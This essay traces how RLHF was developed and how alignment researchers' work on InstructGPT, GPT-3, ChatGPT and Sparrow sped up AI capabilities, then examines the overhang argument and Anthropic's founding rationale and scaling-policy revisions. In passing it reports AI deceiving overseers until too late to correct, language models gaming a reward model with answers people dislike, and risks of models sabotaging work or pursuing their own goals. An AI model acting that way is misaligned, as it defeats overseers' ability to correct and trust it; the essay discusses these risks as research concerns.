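In June 2017 Paul Christiano, one of the two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, published a method for teaching machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula. His co-authors included Dario Amodei at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind. People compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one, and the software learned from their choices. People had to judge less than 1% of what the software did.

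Five years later, OpenAI used this method, RLHF, to train ChatGPT. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and later at OpenAI, recounts how that happened in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance capabilities while calling it safety work. He regrets his own part in this and no longer takes his former colleagues' stated motives at face value, so his account is probably more reliable on who led each project than on why they did it.

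### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which doesn't necessarily make it helpful. When someone asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what a list in a piece of computer code was for, it replied with four multiple-choice options and left it at that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions much more reliably. They hired about 40 contractors and went through these steps:

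1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning. It used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare.
3. A second, smaller model, the reward model, learned to score answers. If answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores mean 50%, a one-point lead 73% and a two-point lead 88%. Training adjusted the scores to fit the contractors' choices.
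4. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

People take no part in the last step, so a fairly small number of human choices can steer a lot of training. But the reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained against it for long enough will find answers that score well but that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from its behaviour after the first step. The penalty is a constant, *β*, times the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability after the first step. If *β* is 0.1, an answer that is now ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points.

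### Why alignment researchers wanted it

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to train it to take actions that people rated highly. He expected this to cause problems with stronger systems, because people can't easily judge the consequences of a complicated action, and because a deceptive AI might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted to work on those problems, but in 2017 most researchers he spoke to had little interest in them because they thought training an AI on expensive human judgements was impractical.

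RLHF was supposed to come first, followed by methods that helped people judge work too difficult to judge alone. Christiano proposed "iterated amplification", which combines many AI assistants to answer questions that one couldn't. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Leike's proposal, recursive reward modelling, was to use AIs trained with human feedback to help people evaluate the next AIs.

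All of these work best with an AI that can discuss things in words. Christiano had planned to apply RLHF to language models by the middle of 2018 and to have a prototype of amplification by the end of the year. He tried an early version in 2017 with Alec Radford, who went on to build the first GPT model, but language models were then too weak for the results to look promising. For a safety researcher in that position, better language models were a research tool as well as a step towards AGI.

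### Scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei drew that conclusion most forcefully. GPT-1 had been mainly Radford and Ilya Sutskever's project, but Amodei pushed to scale it up, partly on the grounds that this would help alignment research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao, the author of *Empire of AI*, that he wanted a language model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". Irving supported him, and later told Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano has told Ngo that he didn't support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that he opposed the strategy inside OpenAI. Christiano seems not to have criticized it publicly while he worked there.

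GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in 2020, had 175 billion. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 graphics chips in a new supercomputer that Microsoft was supplying for GPT-3, at a time when researchers considered a project large if it used a few dozen. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. By Hao's account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the larger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that the company would have time to make it safe before others caught up. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

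This argument depends on the assumption that powerful AI is inevitable. If nobody else was going to build such models, OpenAI had no reason to use up its lead time building them and could have studied smaller ones for longer. Hao makes the same point about OpenAI's habit of building risky systems to prepare for riskier ones, which she thinks made sense only if AGI was coming regardless.

The models also helped OpenAI raise money. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, who had doubts about Microsoft's proposed investment in the company. Gates wanted an AI that could read books and answer questions about them, and the demonstration reassured him enough for the deal to go ahead. Microsoft invested $1 billion, which helped pay for GPT-3. If Amodei and his colleagues had declined to scale up GPT-1, OpenAI might have found another project that impressed Gates,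 but he had not been impressed by its robotic hand or its video-game players.

In January 2020 Amodei's team also published a paper on "scaling laws", describing how a language model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. The paper helped convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. Ngo originally cited it as evidence that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even research that would obviously speed up the field. Commenters replied that OpenAI had kept it private for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the claim because he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as senior author, but he still thinks the paper accelerated the field.

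### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

By 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI since its founding and had developed PPO, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. He was sympathetic to safety and had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for practical research. His argument that a model able to look things up would be more honest persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders, to join the project. But in a comment on Ngo's essay, a member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team at the time says he told everyone involved that this was obviously a bad reason.

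InstructGPT came from Christiano's part of the company. After he and his team had used RLHF to produce good summaries of text, Ryan Lowe led an effort to apply the method to products. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, took over the alignment team.

Ouyang and colleagues published the results in March 2022. Their raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no supervised fine-tuning. They still preferred the smaller model when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples of good answers. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had the prompt.

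Training the largest InstructGPT with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was currently a better investment than training bigger ones. Because the method cost little and didn't make the product worse, it was good for OpenAI's sales. The researchers also presented the result as good news for alignment, since companies are more likely to adopt a safety method with those advantages.

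InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some respects. When it had to answer from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When a prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers. But during training the contractors put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, and InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be. The researchers acknowledged that they had aligned it to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

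ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and InstructGPT's techniques. A researcher who was on the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because the main thing missing was WebGPT's unreliable browsing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

Google's response to ChatGPT is good evidence of a race in the strict sense. According to Hao, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, had urged his division after GPT-3 to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders hadn't agreed. After ChatGPT, they declared a "code red" and merged Google Brain with DeepMind to build what became Gemini. GPT-3 had interested researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies, but their employers changed plans only after ChatGPT became popular.

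### Gopher and Sparrow at DeepMind

DeepMind's path was similar, and one of the same people led it. In 2018 its leaders expected AGI to come from agents that learned in simulated worlds. Shane Legg had set up two teams that took AGI seriously. One worked on safety, and the other, which some staff nicknamed the "danger team", was meant to build AGI. The danger team spent a while on a virtual world in which creatures would evolve intelligence by hunting one another. Hassabis thought language had limited value to a machine with no experience of the things words refer to.

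Irving, who joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, disagreed with him. He brought a memo called "Language Is Enough", which argued that a model can learn about the world from text because people have put much of their experience of it into words. Irving also knew that OpenAI had much larger models than it had released. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but according to Mallaby he urged them to do better. Mallaby writes that a race "had begun without DeepMind even realizing it".

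In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which DeepMind presented in 2022 as alignment research. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. He later said people needed RLHF to build a real chatbot, since the raw networks "were not that compelling to talk to". According to Ngo, Sparrow was important for the development of Gemini.

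People at DeepMind gave two safety reasons for this work. They said that good safety research required large language models, and that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by trial and error, so speeding up their progress was worthwhile. Ngo finds the second reason hard to believe, because RLHF itself trains language models by trial and error. Using RLHF doesn't strictly conflict with that reason, since a language model with a little reinforcement learning might still be safer than an agent trained only with reinforcement learning. But people who held this view had a reason to be cautious about RLHF, and Ngo doesn't think they were.

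### "Someone else would do it"

Ngo doesn't remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, but he expects they thought someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't. The obvious candidates were DeepMind, with Sparrow, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded in 2021. Anthropic had also published papers on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Alignment researchers led the work at both companies. If they also told themselves that someone else would do it, each group was using the others as its excuse, and Ngo calls the result a colossal failure of coordination.

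He may exaggerate how closed this circle was. By early 2022 Google had a chatbot called LaMDA, trained without RLHF, so a company outside the community's influence had much of what it needed to launch, though it hadn't done so. An OpenAI researcher who expected to be replaced was probably right that someone would eventually release a popular chatbot, but had little reason to think it would happen within weeks.

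The replaceability argument also weakens claims of credit for safety work. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, they would have brought its benefits too. People usually avoid this conclusion by taking credit for their good effects and assuming that the bad ones would have happened regardless, which one commenter on Ngo's essay describes as accounting fraud. Christiano answered a similar objection by saying that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". His position is consistent because it makes him responsible for some acceleration as well as some progress on safety, but it leaves open how much of each there was.

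### The overhang argument in numbers

Some safety researchers went further and argued that early progress could slow later progress. Christiano compared under-investment in AI to "dry tinder", because once people realised how valuable AI was, money would pour in and progress would be abrupt. For the same reason, he preferred that training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. If the most anyone could afford was $100 billion, a developer spending $1 billion could still increase its budget a hundredfold, while one spending $10 billion could increase it only tenfold.

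In the comments on Ngo's essay, a defender of the argument says it depends on how long the world spends with nearly dangerous AI and doesn't require AGI to arrive later. The commenter reasons that researchers can learn more from such systems and governments will take them more seriously. Christiano likewise expected most effective safety work to happen at that stage.

Suppose the computing power available for training an AI is 1 unit now and doubles every year. An AI trained with 16 units is alarming, and one trained with 64 could take over the world. In the first case below, developers use all the computing power as it becomes available. In the second, they hold back until year 7, then use all 128 available units at once. The last two cases add an investment boom, after which the supply quadruples every year.

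| | Alarming AI | Dangerous AI | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use it as it comes** | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| **Hold back until year 7** | Year 7 | Year 7 | Almost none |
| **Use it as it comes, boom from year 2** | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 year |
| **Use it as it comes, boom from year 4** | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |

If the supply of chips is steady, the argument is quite strong, because developers who hold back gain only one year overall and lose two years in which they could have studied alarming systems. But if early progress sets off a boom in year 2, the dangerous AI arrives three years sooner than if they had held back, in exchange for one year with alarming systems. Someone who thinks that year is worth more than three ordinary ones could still accept the trade.

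Delaying the boom from year 2 to year 4 looks better still, since the dangerous AI comes a year later and the time between the two stages stays the same. In this model, the argument for using chips as they become available therefore doesn't support a product launch that persuades investors to pay for many more. One commenter objects that a boom would have come whenever the race started, and that a later one would have been faster. If the chip supply grew sixteenfold each year after a boom in year 4, the dangerous AI would arrive after four and a half years, half a year later than with a boom in year 2 but with half a year less warning.

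Spending has looked more like a boom than steady investment. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39% of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. These figures don't prove that ChatGPT caused all of the growth, or that manufacturers can expand without limit; another commenter thinks they are already making chips as fast as current technology allows. But the argument depended on hardware supply being hard to increase, and investors have put enormous sums into increasing it.

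Sam Altman used the overhang argument too. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help relieve a potential overhang of computing power. Altman later planned to raise huge sums to build chip factories, which would add to the overhang he had said he was worried about. Ngo says he had believed Altman until then. The reversal is better evidence about Altman than about the argument, but it shows how easily someone who wanted to move fast could use the argument.

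Ngo complains more broadly that people in the community found reasons to speed up almost every ingredient of AI progress, including algorithms, investment, public awareness and American visas for researchers, each time assuming that some other ingredient would be the limit. He adds that many of them now expect a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without needing more chips, and that if they are right, their earlier work has been bringing it closer. Defenders reply that even this process would be slower with fewer chips, so it is still better for it to start early. One commenter expects it to start during the largest expansion of computing power so far, which would weaken that defence.

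### Christiano, Habryka and Ngo on RLHF

Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers couldn't properly study the harder problems of alignment until they had tried the basic solution and seen how it failed, and that working on it had also taught them how to put ideas into practice. As for the harm, he thought RLHF made little difference to AI companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

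Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was very confused, since RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano answered that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model since 2020, made ChatGPT free and easy to use, and released it to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

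Ngo sides with Habryka, citing the raters' preference for the smallest InstructGPT over a model more than a hundred times its size. He adds in brackets that the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning, which is incorrect. If it were true, the result would badly undermine Christiano's argument. Ngo's mistake probably arose because Ouyang and colleagues used a supervised model as the baseline for comparing all their others. The comparison he cites therefore measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, which Christiano never denied was powerful. Hassabis's remark about raw networks also fails to separate the two effects.

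In a less famous result from the same paper, raters preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model with 175 billion parameters about 73% of the time. That is clearly above the 50% expected if RLHF added nothing, which casts doubt on the "nearly as well" claim. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, told Ngo that InstructGPT had probably adapted too closely to the contractors who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues found much the same preferences among contractors who hadn't contributed training data, although these came from the same agencies. Ngo conceded that Barnes's point could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

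OpenAI later trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate highly rated answers and the next with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests suggesting that the improvement was real but modest, though the versions may have differed in other ways too. Habryka and Ngo both point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, which was notorious for its unhinged replies and apparently not trained with RLHF. A commenter on Christiano's post thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because supervised models from other companies behaved much better.

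RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better and less embarrassing to OpenAI, but we can't tell how many users or investors ChatGPT would have lost without it. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of ChatGPT's total effect were closer than their tone suggested. Habryka attributed an extra $10 billion of AI investment to ChatGPT, which was 2% to 5% of his estimated total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the money would go more directly towards AGI and that competition between Google and Microsoft could be especially harmful.

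Christiano later estimated that all his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up progress during those years by a few tenths of a percent. At three tenths of a percent, that is a little over four days. He had a stake in the answer, and he made this guess before most of the spending that followed. He also said that safety-minded people had done more harm by helping to train language models than by developing RLHF, which fits his reported opposition to scaling up GPT-2.

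The safety benefits are just as hard to measure. Ngo says the more ambitious methods RLHF was meant to lead to were mostly never developed, and he knows of only two serious attempts at them inside OpenAI, neither of which got very far. Christiano admits he expected debate and similar techniques to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. He therefore finds it a fairly compelling objection that he could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime.

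Sam Marks, who leads research on overseeing advanced models at Anthropic, disagrees with Ngo. He thinks RLHF was the right first step because, without it, nobody could tell whether a more complicated method added anything. He also credits past alignment work with helping to produce AIs that could do serious harm but mostly don't. Ngo replies that much of what has gone well was luck.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is seldom impressed by OpenAI, praised the team's paper on summarising text because the researchers had realised that their method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured when. Ngo, who hadn't known this, called it surprising and said it moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet at the time and only looks bad in hindsight.

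### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, chose instead to share less of its work while OpenAI was preparing GPT-2. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced the change in November 2018. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) called this "nondisclosed-by-default research". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted the rule that most results would stay inside MIRI "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually because publication would make AI safer. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the experiment would be useful because others could see what came of it.

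Ngo gives MIRI credit for accepting a loss of prestige to avoid speeding up AI. But an organization can keep its research secret and still be in the race, and Ngo believes MIRI hoped for a time to build an AGI of its own, based on a much deeper theory of intelligence. Its research also had little in common with GPT-3, so the results it withheld might not have helped the frontier companies much. The harm to science is clearer, because other researchers can't correct or build on work they haven't read.

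Chain-of-thought prompting is a better test of withholding ideas. It involves asking a language model to reason step by step, which makes it better at hard problems. A researcher known as Janus knew about it more than a year before it became mainstream, and Ngo believes Janus avoided publicising it for fear of accelerating capabilities. A commenter on Ngo's essay says he pressed EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, to keep quiet about it too. Others spread the idea anyway. The commenter doubts that his efforts made much difference and isn't sure he would do the same again.

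Researchers who withhold ways to make AI more capable also get little reward for it. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague recalls that in early 2023 his colleagues discussed several easy ways to improve language models, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. The group published none of these ideas and went back to theory. He says it had trouble keeping staff and raising money for the next two years.

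## Anthropic: from founding rationale to frontier company

Dario Amodei wanted to work on the largest models and to decide when others could use them. At OpenAI, he had led the training of GPT-3 but did not control its release. According to Karen Hao, he and several colleagues felt that Altman had settled the terms of GPT-3's launch while letting them believe they still had a say. They left, and in 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and others founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

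They were in a hurry because scaling laws implied that each new generation of models would cost more to train, which left a newcomer only a short time to catch up. "So if we wanted to leave and do something, we're on a clock," one of them told Hao. She adds that Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed and regularly used the phrase "unlike Sam" in company meetings.

### The founding argument

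The company set out its reasoning two years later in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI may change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps starting within a decade.
2. Nobody knows how to train very powerful AI to behave well reliably, and competition may push companies or countries to deploy AI they can't trust.
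3. Safety researchers need frontier models to work on the problem.
4. Some organisation must therefore both build such models and put safety first.
5. Powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful developers to be in the lead.

The first four steps paraphrase what Anthropic wrote. Anthropic only implied the fifth, the inevitability premise. It came closest to stating this premise when it said it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

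The first step is about timelines, and Anthropic supported it with estimates of computing power. The best models of 2023 had used perhaps 50 times as much computing power as GPT-3, and Anthropic expected the figure to grow another thousandfold in five years. It thought publicly available facts supported a better than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade, though its staff tended to be more confident. A 10% chance is plenty to justify research on safety, but it is a weaker reason to help build the technology unless other people would build it about as soon.

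Anthropic also described rapid progress as a predictable consequence of growth in computing power. It treated that growth as a given, even though its founders had contributed to it through their scaling laws, which helped to justify the cost of GPT-3.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the third step. The worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's performance changes as models grow, and if large models turn out to be dangerous, someone has to produce the evidence. Using another company's model over the internet wouldn't be enough, because researchers need to study its inner workings and retrain it. These are good reasons for safety researchers to work inside a frontier company, but the founders had already been doing that at OpenAI. To justify starting a new company, they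 also had to believe that OpenAI's leaders couldn't be trusted.

Anthropic admitted the plan was risky. It said it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems.

### Money from safety-minded investors

Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz invested on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, who had arranged Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI four years earlier. About a year later Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was later convicted of fraud, bought $500 million of non-voting shares in a $580 million round.

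This money mattered more than the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, since it paid for most of Anthropic's first two years. Other investors might have replaced it, since Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested early and Amazon later put in $8 billion. But Amazon invested after ChatGPT had shown that such models could sell. Before that, a company that planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research and keep its best model off the market would probably have had trouble finding investors who didn't share its fears.

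Many people in the AI safety community treated Anthropic as their own project. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an insider's reflection on the community's strategy, describes the plan as of 2024. Its supporters assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, so they would back Anthropic heavily as a place to do research and try out voluntary commitments, and as a way to gain a "seat at the table". A commenter replied that this was the plan of one circle, and that others in the field had wanted to keep different options open.

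### A laboratory for alignment

Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, described a general-purpose language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Its researchers complained that most alignment work dealt with narrow systems or was speculative. They argued that large language models were now good enough for people to work on alignment directly, and that anyone who could do so "needs a good excuse for not doing so". They wanted to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless.

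In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that no such assistant existed, so Anthropic had to invent one, the predecessor of Claude, to have something to align. He finds it absurd to call this tackling alignment directly.

He has a point about the word "alignment", since by this standard almost any product can count as a safety experiment. The effect on the race is less clear. OpenAI was already turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, so general assistants were coming whether or not Anthropic built one. But alignment researchers were also leading that project.

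Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and by March 2023 Anthropic had begun deploying Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. Ngo, who criticises the company for much else, calls the decision laudable.

By holding back its chatbot, Anthropic lost the chance to launch the first hugely popular one. This is one of the clearest cases of a frontier company giving up a commercial advantage for safety. It also shows how briefly one company can delay the technology on its own, because a rival released a chatbot about half a year later. People who believe that another company will take the place of any that holds back can cite this in their favour. But the rival was OpenAI, where people from the same small community had done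 much of the work, so the case doesn't show that a company without ties to that community would have moved as fast.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

In *Core views* Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to "advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It promised to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities. Some readers took this to mean that Anthropic would never release a model much better than its competitors'. One was Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field. He expected the company to compete by being safer and more reliable.

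A month later TechCrunch reported on a document Anthropic had shown to investors. The company planned to build a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day, which would require spending a billion dollars over 18 months. Ellen and others were dismayed, partly because they learned about the plan from a journalist.

Anthropic then released several things its competitors didn't have. In 2023, Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus became popular with programmers, and that October Anthropic was the first to release a model that could operate a web browser by itself. Ellen concedes that none of these was a major advance, and that one could argue Anthropic had kept its word.

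In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models were tools of national strategic consequence. Anthropic can't say that about its own model and also claim to be following the frontier at a distance. Its written promise was vague enough that the company may never have broken it, but the people who gave it money, staff and goodwill because they understood the promise to be stronger have reason to feel misled.

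### The race to the top

Anthropic tried to reduce the danger of racing by changing what companies compete over. It wanted to replace a "race to the bottom", in which each company skimps on safety because its rivals do, with a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good safety practice puts pressure on others to match it. Anthropic hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy, announced in September 2023, would start a race to the top. Amodei told *Time* that he wanted to "pull the ecosystem in a direction where everyone can be the good guy".

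The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model described earlier shows what this strategy has to overcome. If *μ*, the importance of skill, is still 1 and no team knows any team's skill, adding a third fully hostile team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67% (1 − 1/3). To bring it back to 50%, the newcomer would have to reduce enmity among all three teams from 1 to two thirds (1 − 1/(3 × ⅔) = ½). By Hao's account, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in bitterness, which would have made this harder.

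In the model, safety only slows a team down. Amodei was betting that it could also help a company win, because business customers want reliable products and many good researchers prefer a careful employer. Regulators might also require every company to adopt one company's safety practices. If safety brings enough of these rewards, a careful new competitor can make the others safer even though it adds another company to the race.

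### The scaling policy of 2023

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened without it. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft.

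Anthropic said the system "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models improved faster than its safeguards. By May 2025 the wording was more direct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

With this commitment, Anthropic partly rejected the replaceability argument. Someone who believes a rival will immediately do whatever they decline to do has no reason to promise to stop. Anthropic was saying that some things were too dangerous for it to do, even if others might do them.

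The promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The wider exception was in a footnote, and many people still believed the promise was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

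In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define each safety level before it reached the one below. It considered the promise needlessly complex. Two months later, it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and removed the implied commitment to pause. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, led the rewrite. Anthropic (2026) said it had overestimated how clear the danger thresholds would be. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show the risk was low, but the results didn't prove the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and rivals to act by showing them clear warning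 signs, but it didn't have any.

The other reason was competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world "less safe". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

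In the new policy, the replaceability argument, which Anthropic had only implied in 2023, became its stated reason for weakening a safety commitment. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it won't promise to do alone. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict future requirements that it could relax if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts with milder ones that it will tighten if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

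The new approach makes "marginal risk" important. This is the danger a model adds to what already exists. Suppose four companies each sell a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and the yearly chance of an attack is 4% if at least one of these models is available and 1% if none is. If only one company withdraws its model, the chance stays at 4%, so the marginal risk of selling that model is zero. All four companies can truthfully say this about their own models, although together they have raised the chance by three percentage points. Under the new policy, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve any decision to go ahead that relies partly on a marginal-risk argument.

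The timing made some people suspicious. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule out such a crossing with confidence. If a model crossed that threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The new policy has only a higher threshold. However, Anthropic had already committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and it published one on 10 February.

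The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first but changed their minds. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one that gave it a motive to deny that its models had crossed a threshold. They also valued the new public list of safety goals and the new risk reports, which are due every three to six months and cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Still, Anthropic chooses its own goals and largely assesses its own progress. An actual pause would also have shown the world, as no report can, that the company took the danger seriously.

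### The charge of "moderate accelerationism"

Ellen's critique of Anthropic covers the founders' whole careers. He calls them "moderate accelerationists" and argues that they repeatedly sped up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for it. He compares them to a conservator who breaks the handles off Roman vases to learn how to protect them, reasoning that vandals will eventually break them anyway. Ellen acknowledges that his case is one-sided.

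Ellen's strongest evidence predates Anthropic. The founders worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Google was reluctant to train giant models until ChatGPT appeared. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and infers that the founders were wrong to think someone else would soon have done the same.

Ngo agrees about the history, saying that Amodei's early racing for OpenAI did much to create the problem he now claims to be solving by racing for Anthropic, and that the company ignores this in public. He has also heard its staff give several reasons for their work, sometimes alignment and sometimes beating OpenAI or China. With so many reasons, it is hard to imagine an event that would persuade them all to stop.

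The two critics show that Anthropic has competed hard since 2021, but not that it made others go faster. Its founding may even have slowed OpenAI for a while, since OpenAI lost much of the team that had built GPT-3. OpenAI still released ChatGPT within two years, and by then it had another capable competitor.

Ellen also objects to what Anthropic did once it needed large sums of money. In 2024 it agreed with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company, to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies, and in 2025 it won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. These deals make it harder for the company to present itself as a restraint on competition between states, though they don't prove that Anthropic abandoned safety.

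### Research at the frontier

Anthropic's defenders begin with its research, arguing that people who worry about AI must work on the most advanced systems because otherwise only people who don't worry will. One defender who debated Ellen repeated the overhang argument and added that without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading companies would not have cared about the risk.

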